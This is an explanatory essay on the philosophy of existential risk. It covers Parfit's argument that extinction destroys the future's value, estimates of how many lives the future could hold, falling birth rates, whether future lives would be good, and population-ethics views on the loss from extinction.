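# The expected value of humanity's future and the badness of catastrophes that would destroy it

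## The argument from a lost future

Philosophers disagree about what would make human extinction bad. Many hold that a catastrophe that ended civilisation would be terrible for the people it killed, but that the greater loss would be the future it prevented, which might have lasted for millions of years and contained far more people than have lived so far. This argument from a lost future draws on ethics and on decision theory, the study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain. It bears on how much effort a society should put into preventing nuclear war, engineered pandemics and other threats to humanity as a whole.

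The best-known version comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit (1984), in the last pages of *Reasons and Persons*. Parfit compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Few people would dispute that each is worse than the one before. Parfit asked which gap is larger, the one between peace and the 99% war or the one between the 99% war and extinction. He thought most people would pick the first, but he believed that the second is "very much greater".

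If only the deaths count, most people are right. With eight billion people alive, a war that kills 99% of them kills 7.92 billion, and a war that kills everyone adds just 80 million. Parfit disagreed because of what comes afterwards. Earth will remain habitable for at least another billion years, and civilisation is only a few thousand years old. If that whole possible history were a day, the first five thousand years would take up about 0.4 seconds. The survivors of the 99% war might rebuild and have the rest of the day. Even a much shorter future could reverse the ranking. If a future life counts for as much as a life cut short, just over 7.84 billion future lives, fewer than are being lived now, would make the difference between the two wars greater than the difference between peace and the 99% war.

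Parfit expected classical utilitarians to agree with him because they measure an outcome by its sum of happiness, which extinction would reduce enormously. He also expected agreement from people who see little value in a mere sum of happiness and care instead about science, art and progress towards a just world community, because the highest achievements of these kinds probably lie ahead. The argument therefore does not need utilitarianism, although the versions that use arithmetic rely on something close to it.

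Parfit's guess about most people has held up. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) asked a British sample to compare the three outcomes, with 80% of people dead in the middle case instead of 99%. Of the 213 people who ranked the outcomes in the expected order, 23% judged the second gap to be greater. The share rose to 50% in another group, which read a short text about the long future open to a surviving humanity, and to 77% in a third, which was told that this future would be better than today in every conceivable way. These prompts may have hinted at the wanted answer. Still, the pattern suggests that many people disagree with Parfit because they are thinking about the victims, not because they have considered the long future and rejected it.

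### Expected value

Real choices only change the probabilities of outcomes such as peace and extinction, so the argument needs a way to value a chance. The usual way is to calculate expected value by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*. One option saves a single life for certain, so its expected value is one life. Another has a 10% chance of saving 1,000 people and otherwise saves nobody, so its expected value is 0.1 × 1,000, or 100 lives. Expected value theory favours the second option, even though it will probably save nobody.

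An expected value does not always exist. In *The unexpected value of the future*, Wilkinson (2022) discusses the Pasadena game, a gamble whose outcomes alternate between gains and losses that grow larger as they become less likely. The total depends on the order in which the terms are added, so the game has no expected value. Wilkinson argues that our evidence about the far future supports a probability distribution with the same problem, and he proposes an extension of expected value theory to handle it. Anyone who speaks of "the expected value of the future" is assuming either that some such extension works or that the problem never arises.

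### What counts as an existential catastrophe

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave what is probably the most cited definition of an existential catastrophe: the premature extinction of intelligent life that began on Earth, or the "permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves (2023) asks what such a definition should pick out, and compares definitions based on extinction, lost value and lost expected value.

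Extinction is the simplest criterion, but it needs two qualifications. The extinction has to be premature, since humanity will die out eventually, if only because the universe won't support life forever. It also has to involve more than the end of *Homo sapiens*, since nothing need go wrong if our species gives way to descendants who are just as intelligent and just as capable of wellbeing. Even with these qualifications, the criterion excludes cases that seem about as bad. A nuclear war might leave a small population at subsistence level that never regains advanced technology, or a totalitarian regime might take over the world and never fall.

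A definition by lost value covers these cases because it counts any event that in fact causes the loss of a large fraction of the future's value. But it can be applied only in hindsight. People living under a new world dictatorship could not know whether an existential catastrophe had happened, because the regime might yet collapse. The definition would also seem to count some ordinary acts as existential catastrophes. For example, helping a stranger across the road might affect who meets whom and which children are born, and so lead to a permanent tyranny a century later.

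Greaves prefers to define existential catastrophe in terms of lost *expected* value, given the available evidence. Suppose a world dictatorship has a 1% chance of being overthrown. For illustration, give immediate, painless extinction a value of 0, a free future 100 and a lasting dictatorship 2. Once the regime is in place, the expected value of the future is 0.01 × 100 + 0.99 × 2, or about 3. Nearly all the expected value has been lost, although the best future is still possible. "Potential" in Bostrom's definition therefore should not mean the best future still possible. Greaves concludes that, on the most sensible reading, loss of potential and loss of expected value are the same. An existential catastrophe is then human extinction, or any other event that permanently destroys most of humanity's potential for a good future.

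The zero point in that example comes from Greaves, who defines the value of humanity's future as the amount that would be lost if humanity went extinct immediately and painlessly. She measures other disasters against that loss. As she points out, this measure singles out very bad events only if premature extinction is itself very bad, which the definition cannot establish.

### The premises

With these terms in place, the argument has four premises:

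1. The future could hold vastly many good lives.
2. A life that never begins because of a catastrophe is a loss comparable to other losses.
3. We can change the probability of an existential catastrophe.
4. We should rank our options by their expected value.

Even a small cut in the risk of existential catastrophe can therefore be worth more than almost anything else we might do with the same resources.

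The second premise assumes more than it appears to. In *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley rest much of their case on the claim that the moral importance of an event does not depend on when it happens. Wilkinson calls a similar principle Impartiality, and lists it separately from Aggregation, the principle that one outcome is at least as good as another exactly when the total value of its lives is at least as great. A person can accept Impartiality and reject Aggregation. They may agree that a child's pain in the year 3000 is as bad as a child's pain today, and still see no loss if that child, and everyone else in the year 3000, never exists.

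Aggregation leads to the total view, on which the outcome with the greater sum of wellbeing is better. On this view, adding a good life makes the world better, even though the person who lives it would have missed nothing by not existing. Extinction therefore counts as the loss of every good life that would have followed.

Person-affecting views start from the idea that an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for someone who exists or will exist anyway. On the simplest of these views, people whom a catastrophe prevents from existing have no complaint, because they never exist. Parfit rejected such principles largely because many choices change which people will exist, so a bad policy may be worse for no particular person.

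*Essays on Longtermism* (Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad 2025) roughly defines longtermism as the view that making the far future go better is among the key moral priorities of the present. *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill 2021) defends the stronger view that impact on the far future is the most important feature of what we do today. Both views differ from the claim that preventing extinction is especially valuable, because a longtermist might think it more useful to improve the future than to make it more likely to happen. The guide to the literature on PhilPapers, an index of philosophical research, also draws this distinction.

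### The product

For an action whose only effect is on the risk of catastrophe, the premises reduce to one multiplication:

*gain = change in the probability of avoiding catastrophe × expected value of the future if we avoid it*

In the smallest of six scenarios that Greaves and MacAskill consider, the future holds 10<sup>14</sup> lives in expectation. A programme that raised the chance of such a future by one in a million would add 100 million lives in expectation. Their benchmark for doing good in the near term is anti-malarial bednets, which save a life for about $4,000. Saving 100 million lives at that price would cost $400 billion, so the programme would be more cost-effective than bednets if it cost less than that.

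This result depends on the accuracy of both factors. The first is a difference between two probabilities that nobody can measure directly. The second has to allow for every other catastrophe that might still cut the future short, and it falls to a tiny fraction if lives that never begin do not count. Even someone who accepts both numbers might refuse to put a one-in-a-million chance ahead of lives that we could certainly save.

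The multiplication also leaves out anything an action does to the quality of a future without catastrophe. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) supplies the missing term. Let *P* be the probability of avoiding catastrophe if we do nothing, and *K* the expected value of the future if we avoid it; *P′* and *K′* are the same quantities if we act. With the value of a catastrophe set at zero, the gain is

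(*P′* − *P*) × *K* + *P′* × (*K′* − *K*)

The first term is the product above. The second is the value of a trajectory change, a lasting change in how good the future is, given that no existential catastrophe occurs. The paper illustrates the difference with a strong world government that would cut this century's risk of extinction by bioterrorism from 1% to zero, but would also be somewhat authoritarian, making all of later history 5% less valuable. If *K* is 100 and there are no other risks, the first term is 0.01 × 100, a gain of 1, and the second is 1 × (95 − 100), a loss of 5. Someone who aimed only to minimise existential risk would choose this government, even though it would make the world worse overall.

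### Two losses

Émile Torres (2025), in *Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics*, separates Going Extinct, the process in which people suffer and die, from Being Extinct, the state of affairs afterwards. Everyone agrees that a catastrophe gets worse with each death. Parfit thinks the last death makes it much worse, because all future value disappears at that moment, whereas someone who thinks that only Going Extinct is bad holds that the badness stops increasing there.

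A sudden end of the world would take away the remaining years of everyone alive and everything that would have followed. The two losses are hard to tell apart in ordinary disaster scenarios, which add so much agony and grief. Most participants in the surveys by Coleman and colleagues pictured extinction as involving great suffering. They rated painful extinction worse than painless extinction, though on average they thought both were bad. Schubert and colleagues removed the deaths by describing a catastrophe that leaves people unable to have children. The share of British participants who found the second gap greater rose from 23% to 47%. In an American sample it rose only from 19% to 29%, a difference that could have been due to chance.

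A painless and instantaneous end to humanity would cause no suffering, but it would still kill everyone alive. One can isolate the lost future by estimating what the living would lose and subtracting it. If eight billion people would each have lived another forty years on average, their loss is 320 billion years of life. A population that stayed at eight billion would live through that many years every four decades, so after about eighty years of continued history, the years lost to people not yet born would match the years lost to the living. After that, the loss to people not yet born would keep growing, while the loss to the living would barely increase.

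Simulation shutdown is an ending of this kind. If our world is a computer simulation, whoever runs it could stop it instantly, with no warning to frighten anyone and no survivors to mourn or rebuild. This is very close to the immediate, painless extinction that Greaves uses to measure the value of the future. Someone who thinks that only Going Extinct is bad would count the loss from a shutdown as at most those 320 billion years, however long history would otherwise have continued.

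## How many lives the future could hold, and how good they might be

The first premise of the argument, that the future could hold vastly many good lives, is partly about numbers and partly about quality. Sittler (2018), in *The expected value of the long-term future*, keeps the two apart in a simple formula. Divide the future into periods, such as centuries, and number them 1, 2, 3 and so on. The expected value of the future is then

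*V* = Σ *P*(*t*) × *N*(*t*) × *Q*(*t*)

where Σ means adding up the result for every period *t*. *P*(*t*) is the probability that civilisation survives to period *t*. *N*(*t*) is the number of morally relevant beings we should expect in that period if it does survive, and *Q*(*t*) is the average value of their lives.

For example, suppose that ten billion people live in each century and each century brings a 1% chance of extinction. The survival probabilities are 0.99, 0.99², 0.99³ and so on, which add up to 99. If every life has a value of 1, the future is worth 99 × 10 billion, or about a trillion lives. That is roughly eight times the number of people born so far, but far smaller than the usual estimates in this debate. Most of those come from multiplying the number of people a region could support by how long it could support them, which amounts to setting *P*(*t*) at 1 until some natural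 limit is reached.

Sittler assumes, for simplicity, that the population in a period does not depend on how soon extinction will follow, and that the number of people and their quality of life vary independently. He doubts that either assumption is exactly true. For instance, if people lived around many stars, a disaster at one might not reach the others, so a large population would go together with a low risk of extinction.

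### From one planet to many stars

Newberry (2021), in *How many lives does the future hold?*, first estimates the number of future lives if humanity never leaves Earth. Mammal species typically last one to ten million years, and natural events that could kill everyone are rare, so he takes a million years, or 10,000 centuries, as a reasonable estimate of humanity's natural lifespan. He assumes 11 billion lives in each century, the population the United Nations projected for 2100. That gives about 10<sup>14</sup> (a hundred trillion) lives, or roughly a thousand for every person who has lived so far.

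Our own weapons could drive us extinct much sooner. Newberry thinks this risk matters less to humanity's expected duration than it seems to, because an early extinction would take away at most a million years, whereas a civilisation that learned to protect itself might last for hundreds of millions. Even with a 90% chance of extinction almost immediately, a 10% chance of lasting 100 million years would make the expected duration ten million years.

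In a 2013 paper, Bostrom gave an estimate for life on Earth alone that is a hundred times higher than Newberry's. Thorstad (2023) explains in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* that the estimate assumes one billion people live on Earth at any time for a billion years, with each person living for a century. That makes 10<sup>18</sup> years of life, or 10<sup>16</sup> lives. Bostrom's population is about a tenth of Newberry's but lasts a thousand times as long, so the whole increase comes from duration.

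For much larger numbers, people have to leave Earth. Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, asked how many lives the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies to which ours belongs, could support if an advanced civilisation settled it. He put the number of stars at about 10<sup>13</sup>. A planet-sized computer drawing on the energy of one star could perform about 10<sup>42</sup> operations a second, and a human brain performs about 10<sup>17</sup> or fewer. If computers can run human minds, the supercluster could therefore support

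10<sup>13</sup> × 10<sup>42</sup> ÷ 10<sup>17</sup> = 10<sup>38</sup>

of them at any one time. With lives of about a century, that is 10<sup>38</sup> lives per century. A century has about 3.2 billion seconds, so each second accounts for about 3 × 10<sup>28</sup> lives, which Bostrom rounds to 10<sup>29</sup>.

Bostrom then repeated the estimate without digital minds. If 10<sup>10</sup> people could live around an average star, the supercluster would hold 10<sup>23</sup> people at a time, which works out to over 10<sup>13</sup> lives per second. He gave rates because he was asking how many potential lives are lost with each second of delay in settling space, although he concluded that safety matters far more than speed. Over a billion years, a biological population of that size would add up to 10<sup>30</sup> lives.

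His book *Superintelligence* (2014) gives totals of at least 10<sup>35</sup> biological lives, or 10<sup>58</sup> if minds can be digital. The region considered is now much bigger. In a wiki entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, Pablo (2022) reports Bostrom's estimate that humanity could reach between 10<sup>18</sup> and 10<sup>20</sup> stars. If we use the higher number and assume that every tenth star supports a billion people for a billion years, the result is 10<sup>19</sup> × 10<sup>9</sup> × 10<sup>7</sup> centuries, or 10<sup>35</sup> lives of a century each. For the digital total, *Superintelligence 8*, an online guide to one chapter of the book, estimates that the matter and energy within reach could support at least 10<sup>85</sup> operations altogether. A brain that performs 10<sup>17</sup> operations a second for a century uses about 3 × 10<sup>26</sup>, which leaves enough for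 some 10<sup>58</sup> lives.

| Estimate | Assumptions | Future lives |
|---|---|---|
| Newberry, Earth | 11 billion lives a century for a million years | 10<sup>14</sup> |
| Bostrom in 2013, Earth | 1 billion people for a billion years | 10<sup>16</sup> |
| Newberry, Earth with digital minds | 10<sup>14</sup> minds for a million years | 10<sup>18</sup> |
| Greaves and MacAskill, main estimate | expected number | 10<sup>24</sup> |
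| Newberry, Solar System | 2 × 10<sup>19</sup> lives a century for 2.5 billion years | 10<sup>27</sup> |
| Newberry, overall | expected number | 10<sup>30</sup> |
| Bostrom in 2014, biological | a billion people around every tenth reachable star for a billion years | 10<sup>35</sup> |
| Bostrom in 2014, digital | 10<sup>85</sup> operations | 10<sup>58</sup> |

Two of these figures are expected values, which account for the chance that a scenario never happens, while the rest assume that it does.

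Newberry's estimate of the number of future lives rises from 10<sup>14</sup> to 10<sup>27</sup> if humanity settles the Solar System. He multiplies the population by two billion because the Sun's output is about two billion times the energy that sustains life on Earth. He also extends the duration from a million years to 2.5 billion, because the Sun will shine for another five billion. If humanity settles other stars, he multiplies the population again by the number of stars.

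Digital minds account for the largest jump in the table, the factor of 10<sup>23</sup> between Bostrom's two 2014 totals. In 2003 he put the factor at 10<sup>15</sup>. Part of the increase comes from the 2014 book's more cautious biological estimate, which allows an average of 10<sup>8</sup> people per star instead of 10<sup>10</sup>. The factor is far smaller for Earth alone. Newberry supposes that 1% of the sunlight reaching the ground could power digital minds at about 20 watts each, roughly what a brain uses. That would support about 10<sup>14</sup> minds, ten thousand times his estimate of the biological population. All the digital figures depend on the unsettled question of whether a computer program can have experiences that matter morally.

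Greaves and MacAskill's estimate of 10<sup>24</sup> expected future lives is too large for Earth alone, even with digital minds. A one-in-a-thousand chance of Newberry's Solar System scenario would be enough to give that expected number.

Newberry's overall estimate of 10<sup>30</sup> expected lives is harder to explain. He gives 10<sup>36</sup> lives for settlement of the Milky Way and argues that we should not treat that scenario as practically impossible. But even a one-in-a-thousand chance of it would add 10<sup>33</sup> lives to the expected total, a thousand times his overall estimate. He also describes a sceptic who rules out travel to other stars, gives settlement of the Solar System a one-in-10,000 chance, and expects almost no resources to go to digital minds. He puts this sceptic's expected future at 10<sup>28</sup> lives, but the inputs he lists seem to give about 10<sup>23</sup>.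 Newberry calls the report a working draft that probably contains errors. All of these figures are very large, but the discrepancies are a reason not to rely on any particular exponent.

### What physics allows

Anders Sandberg, an Oxford researcher, has spent years writing a book called *Grand Futures*. He told 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, that we cannot predict the far future well because we do not know what goals people will have. So he starts by asking what the laws of physics would let them do with the energy and matter within reach.

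*What kinds of grand futures are there?* gives possible populations of at least 10 trillion for the Solar System, 10<sup>29</sup> for the Milky Way and 10<sup>38</sup> for settlement across many galaxies. A typical mammal species lasts about a million years, and Earth's biosphere has about a billion years left. Settling the Solar System could extend humanity's future to five billion years, and a civilisation living on starlight elsewhere could last for trillions. With artificial sources of energy, it might continue until protons decay, more than 10<sup>32</sup> years from now.

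The number of lives the future could hold is finite. Sandberg does not expect anyone to travel faster than light, and the expansion of the universe will carry remote galaxies out of reach unless people set out for them within about 100 billion years. Estimates within these limits still differ widely. Sandberg's figure for the Solar System is about two million times smaller than Newberry's, though both present their figures as cautious.

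A civilisation might stay far below these limits. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Sandberg describes a humanity that has turned itself into software and runs indefinitely on solar panels covering part of the Sahara. He doubts that this would last, since sooner or later somebody would want to see the rest of the universe. But a long future with few people is as physically possible as one with many, and judging which to expect requires some explanation of why people, or digital minds, would keep creating more of themselves.

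### Falling birth rates

In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill represents future people as rows of stick figures, each standing for ten billion lives. If Earth's population stayed at ten billion for 500 million years, he would need five million figures. In *With a Whimper* (2023), since published as a chapter in *Essays on Longtermism*, Geruso and Spears reply that three figures, or 30 billion lives, might be enough.

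Their reason is that two-thirds of people already live in countries with birth rates below about 2.05 children per woman, the level needed to keep each generation as large as the one before. The level is above two because about 105 boys are born for every 100 girls, so 100 women need about 205 children to have 100 daughters. The United States, whose birth rate is not especially low for a rich country, had 1.66 children per woman in 2020.

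If the whole world stayed at 1.66 births per woman, with a replacement rate of 2.05, each generation would be about 81% as large as the last. All future generations together would then be about 5.3 times the size of the first. At today's rate, around four billion people are born in 30 years, so by this rough calculation a little over 20 billion births would remain. *Long-term population projections* (Spears, Vyas and colleagues, 2024) gives a more careful estimate, calculated country by country. It follows the United Nations projection to 2100 and then moves every country gradually towards the same birth rate. On that path, about 26 billion births would remain, compared with 120 billion so far, so about four-fifths of all human lives would already have begun.

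The share of human lives still to come depends much more on whether fertility stays below replacement than on exactly how far below it falls. According to Geruso and Spears, 23% of all human lives would still be to come at 1.8 children per woman, and 14% at 1.0. They cite a forecast by the demographers Raftery and Ševčíková that gives a 90% chance of global fertility still being below replacement in 2300. They also know of no country where fertility has fallen to a low level and then returned to a lasting rate high enough to prevent population decline.

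The chapter explicitly allows for a reversal in fertility, so Karpf is unfair in *Defusing the Depopulation Bomb* to accuse the two of dismissing the chance that later generations will want something different. Spears and colleagues calculated the effect of such a reversal. If fertility started to return to replacement in 2125, the population would settle at about eight billion. A return starting in 2175 would leave between two and four billion people.

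Even a small chance of recovery greatly raises the expected number of lives. Suppose there is a 90% chance that births stay low for good, leaving 26 billion lives, and a 10% chance that the population settles at two billion for a million years. If people live to 100, the second case holds 2 × 10<sup>13</sup> lives. The expected total is about 2 × 10<sup>12</sup>, nearly all of it from the unlikely recovery. This is about a fiftieth of Newberry's Earth-bound estimate, but still about eighty times the 26 billion.

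However, a steady population over a million years would be strange. If each generation were 1% smaller than the last, eight billion people would dwindle to about 350,000 in a thousand generations, or some 30,000 years. If each were 1% larger, there would be more than 10<sup>14</sup> people after the same number of generations. A shortage of resources would eventually stop the growth. It is less clear what would stop the decline, and *depopulation and longtermism*, a summary of the published chapter, warns against expecting birth rates to recover automatically.

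Thorstad counts the neglect of population dynamics as one of three mistakes in this literature; the other two concern how authors handle risk. He points out that standard demographic models give a significant chance of a population well below the one billion that Bostrom had called conservative. A defender of the large estimates can reply that, over millions of years, the number of people a place could support is a better guide to population size than present birth rates. That may be so, but it gives little reason to trust either method. Digital minds make long-run population even harder to predict, because a civilisation that could copy minds like other software could grow without anyone having children.

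Depopulation could also shorten the future. Geruso and Spears worry that a population of a few million, or even a few hundred million, might be unable to sustain a complex economy or survive a disaster that a larger one would withstand, though they do not really expect the decline to continue until the last couple has one child. If they are right, a low *N*(*t*) in the next few centuries would, in Sittler's terms, reduce *P*(*t*) in every later century. So their argument gives people who care about the long future a reason to worry about low birth rates, as well as to doubt the largest estimates of future lives.

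### Other civilisations

The estimates for space also assume that other civilisations won't have settled the stars before us. For his figure of 10<sup>58</sup>, Bostrom assumes that no other civilisations exist in the observable universe. In *Astronomical Waste*, he had considered only one supercluster, partly because the larger the region, the less certain we can be that nobody else will have settled it before we arrive. If others have, there will be less room for humanity and *N*(*t*) will be smaller.

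If humanity died out, another species might develop a technological civilisation on Earth, or aliens might settle the space we would have used. Brauner and Grosse-Holz, in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, add the possibility of an uncontrolled AI that outlives us. In any of these cases, the loss from extinction is the value of our future minus the value of whatever replaces it.

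The possibility that something would replace humanity does little to reduce an astronomical loss unless a good replacement is almost certain. Suppose that our future would be worth 100, and that there is a 40% chance of a replacement worth 60. The expected loss is 100 − 0.4 × 60, or 76. Even a 90% chance of a replacement exactly as good as us would leave an expected loss of 10, a tenth of the value of our future. That value may be a number with thirty zeros, in which case the expected loss would still have twenty-nine.

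A civilisation that replaced us might also be worse than nothing, in which case our extinction would be a greater loss than the whole value of our own future. Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect humanity's descendants to share more of our considered values than aliens or another species would. They conclude that the possibility of replacement should make people who are pessimistic about a human future noticeably less opposed to it, because the alternative is probably worse. It should also make optimists value survival somewhat less, since another civilisation might do some good too.

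### Whether the average life would be good

A large population makes the future better only if the average life in it is good. If *Q*(*t*) is negative over most of the future, more people and more time make the total worse. Writers in this debate mostly let good and bad lives offset each other, and leave aside whether misery should count for more than an equal amount of happiness.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz first try extrapolating from the present. Most people seem to find their lives worth living, and many measures of human wellbeing have improved. But the present looks worse when animals are included. There are three to four times as many farmed land animals as people, and about 13 times as many farmed fish. Most farmed animals live on factory farms, probably in conditions that make their lives not worth living. Wild animals are far more numerous, and many of them die painfully soon after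 birth.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz model what would happen if humanity spread this mixture to other planets. The total is positive if they weight each being by its number of neurons, but not if they use the square root of that number. The square root gives small creatures more weight, so an animal with a ten-thousandth of our neurons counts for a hundredth of a person instead of a ten-thousandth. There is no agreed way to choose between the two weightings, so we can't tell from this extrapolation whether the future would be better than nothing.

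Brauner and Grosse-Holz's main argument for optimism is about what powerful beings will want. Future beings might share the moral preferences we would have after long and careful reflection, care about things to which we are indifferent, or want exactly what we would most like to avoid. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think the last case is unlikely because the range of possible preferences is huge and very few are the exact reverse of ours. Loving suffering itself would take unusually specific tastes, and a civilisation that loved giant sculptures, for example, would have no special reason to create it. If technology helps people get what they want, it should therefore produce more of what we value than of what we hate.

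Most of the suffering on farms comes from indifference. People wanted cheap meat and did not care enough about the chickens. They killed 65 billion of them in 2016, according to Sittler. He thinks that those who control the future will probably have good lives, because they could put a stop to a life that was not worth living. The danger is to beings without that control, who might be animals or digital minds created to do a job.

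Brauner and Grosse-Holz reply that a few minds designed for happiness might outweigh many designed for work without regard for their welfare, because a mind designed for happiness could hold much more wellbeing than a mind designed for work would hold suffering. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* uses "super-beneficiary" for a being that is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into wellbeing. People could use the same skills to design minds for agony, but Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect far fewer to want to. Their optimism therefore depends a good deal on some people caring enough to create happy minds.

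Brauner and Grosse-Holz find that letting our descendants decide whether to settle space adds little value, even though they will know more than we do and could choose not to if it looked like a bad idea. In a model where the value of the future probably lies between −0.9 and 0.9, the option to refrain is worth only 0.07. This is because descendants who would use the option well would mostly have built a decent future without it, and a cruel or indifferent civilisation would settle space anyway.

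*The Future Might Not Be So Great* (Anthis, 2022) draws a more pessimistic conclusion from much of the same evidence. Humans have a long record of cruelty to one another and to animals. If digital minds are cheap to make, the most numerous beings in the future may be small, strange minds with no political power, and people have shown very little concern for minds of that kind. Someone might threaten to torture thousands of simulated people to extort resources from a rival. Greater wealth might not help, since many of the best-off people today are unhappy.

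The disagreement is partly about how to read the same facts. Anthis lists factory farming under two opposing headings. Nobody set out to make animals suffer, which suggests that people mostly mean well, but people could now end the practice and choose not to. He scored each of his arguments and combined the scores by several methods. The total was highly negative about 30% of the time, weakly negative 40% and weakly positive 30%, and almost never highly positive. These percentages describe how his own judgements add up under different methods, not the chances of a good or bad future, and he asks readers to treat all such estimates very cautiously.

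Perhaps nobody can tell how good the distant future will be. *Axiological Cluelessness* (2025) (axiology is the theory of value) argues this from the record of forecasting. Philip Tetlock found that the accuracy of political and economic experts' predictions fell towards chance about five years ahead. Even population and climate projections seldom run much beyond a century. On this argument, someone who knows nothing about the value of the world in a million years should treat every possible utopia as no more likely than an equally extreme dystopia. The good and bad futures then cancel out, and the expected value of the long-term future is zero, however many lives it holds.

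This goes further than the forecasting evidence supports. Economists who cannot predict growth ten years ahead may still have reason to think that people will prefer comfort to pain then, and the argument from preferences depends only on something like that remaining true. The paper replies that such principles may also stop holding over millions of years. But if that is possible rather than certain, some reason for optimism remains, and the probabilities of good and bad futures need not be exactly equal.

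If the future holds enough lives, its expected value can be astronomical even when those lives are only slightly more likely to be good than bad. Take a future of *N* lives that are either all good, with a value of 1 each, or all bad, with a value of −1 each. If the probability that they are good is *p*, the expected value is (2*p* − 1) × *N*. *Axiological Cluelessness* sets the threshold for astronomical value at 10<sup>14</sup>. For a future of 10<sup>16</sup> lives to reach it, *p* must be 50.5%. For 10<sup>28</sup> lives, *p* must be only very slightly above 50%. With the 30 billion lives that Geruso and Spears project, the expected value is below the threshold even if *p* is 100%. *Axiological Cluelessness* finds the same pattern with a more detailed model.

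A huge number of possible future lives does not guarantee that the future's expected value is positive. With so much at stake, lowering the probability of a good future from slightly above 50% to slightly below could change the expected value from astronomically good to astronomically bad, and nobody can estimate that probability to ten decimal places. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, Sandberg raises the further doubt that there may be kinds of value no existing mind can appreciate, since consciousness and justice appeared late in the history of the universe. He compares us to primordial slime that thinks photosynthesis is the greatest value there is.

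You do not have to be clueless, or even a pessimist, for bad futures to matter a great deal. Suppose that there is a 90% chance of a good future worth 100 and a 10% chance of a very bad one worth −500. The expected value is

0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × (−500) = 90 − 50 = 40

If the bad future were empty and so had a value of zero, the expected value would be 90. If the bad future were worth −900, the expected value would be zero.

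The bad future could be that much worse even if none of its inhabitants had an unusually terrible life. Suppose that the good future holds 10<sup>30</sup> lives worth 1 each, and that the bad one holds 10<sup>31</sup> lives worth −1 each. With the same probabilities, the expected value is 0.9 × 10<sup>30</sup> − 0.1 × 10<sup>31</sup>, or −10<sup>29</sup>. It is negative because the bad future, though only one-ninth as likely, has ten times as many people. If we assumed, as Sittler does, that numbers and quality vary independently, we would miss this effect completely. A civilisation that mass-produced minds as cheap labour might be very crowded and very bad, but one that produced them for the sake of their happiness would be just as crowded and would raise the expected value.

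## Whether lives that never begin count as a loss

If an event can be bad only by being bad for somebody, the loss of a future with 10<sup>30</sup> good lives is bad only for the people alive when it happens.

Utilitarians disagree about whether lives that never begin count as a loss. Henry Sidgwick wrote in 1874 that a universal refusal to have children would be "the greatest of conceivable crimes". Jan Narveson argued in 1967 that it would not be bad at all and that we therefore have no duty to keep humanity going. Elizabeth Finneron-Burns reaches a similar conclusion from contractualism, roughly the view that an act is wrong if it violates a principle that nobody could reasonably reject. If extinction imposed no burden on the people alive at the time, they would have no grounds for rejecting a principle that allowed it.

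Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, sorts the positions into three groups. On *equivalence views*, extinction is exactly as bad as the suffering and early deaths that bring it about. On *further-loss views*, it is also bad because of what it prevents from ever happening. On *pro-extinctionist views*, a world without us would be better than one with us. Nearly everyone in each group agrees that killing eight billion people would be terrible. They disagree about extinction that happens because everybody freely decides to have no children. This would be harmless on an equivalence view, possibly a vast loss on a further-loss view, and an improvement on a pro-extinctionist view.

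Torres holds a qualified equivalence view and still sees very strong reasons to prevent a catastrophe that would kill everyone. But those reasons apply almost as strongly to a catastrophe that would kill 99% of us. Anyone who thinks, as Parfit did, that most of the badness of killing everyone comes from losing the last 1% needs a further-loss view.

### Five ways to value the same future

In a hypothetical world, ten people each have a lifetime welfare of 50, on a scale where a life below zero is not worth living. All ten will live out their lives whatever happens, so the example leaves out the harm of dying early. The possible futures differ only in who, if anyone, lives after them. In the good future, another 1,000 people live at 60. In the drab future, another 1,000 live at 10. In the mixed future, 900 people live at 60 and 100 live at −20.

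The table shows how much better each future is than one in which nobody comes after the ten. A positive number means extinction would be a loss. The averaging row gives changes in average welfare, so its numbers are on a different scale from the others.

| View | Good future | Drab future | Mixed future |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total view | +60,000 | +10,000 | +52,000 |
| Averaging view | +9.9 | −39.6 | +2.0 |
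| Critical-level view (level of 20) | +40,000 | −10,000 | +32,000 |
| Simple person-affecting view | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Asymmetry, simple version | 0 | 0 | −2,000 |

The best argument for the total view is probably symmetry. Nearly everyone agrees that a life of constant agony makes the world worse, even though the person would otherwise never have existed. If agony counts against creating a life, it is hard to see why happiness should not count in favour of creating one.

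The best-known objection to the total view is what Parfit called the repugnant conclusion. Ten billion people with a welfare of 100 each have a total welfare of one trillion, while two trillion people with a welfare of 1 each have a total of two trillion. On the total view the second world is better, although every life in it is barely worth living. Parfit imagined such people as never suffering but having nothing except "muzak and potatoes".

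Mogensen (2023), in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, argues that this objection may bear directly on extinction. Human activity has greatly reduced the number of wild animals, and without us there might be many more. If their lives are barely worth living, the total view could favour a planet full of animals over one with a smaller number of happy people. Mogensen does not claim that it would. Many wild animals' lives may not be worth living, and human technology might be the only way to save the biosphere when the Sun grows too bright, about a billion years from now.

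Some philosophers avoid the repugnant conclusion by giving each life two scores, one for higher goods such as friendship or understanding and one for simple pleasures and pains. They total each score separately and compare the second totals only when the first are equal. No number of lives with only simple pleasures can then outweigh one life that contains higher goods. But in its simplest form, this view also implies that the slightest surplus of higher goods outweighs any amount of simple pain, which many people will find no easier to accept.

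On the averaging view, the value of an outcome depends on the average welfare of everyone who ever lives. This fits the thought that we want life to go well rather than want more of it, and it gives the drab future a low value. But it makes the value of our successors depend on how their lives compare with ours. If the 1,000 future people had lives at 50, as good as those of the original ten, the average would not change and extinction would be no loss.

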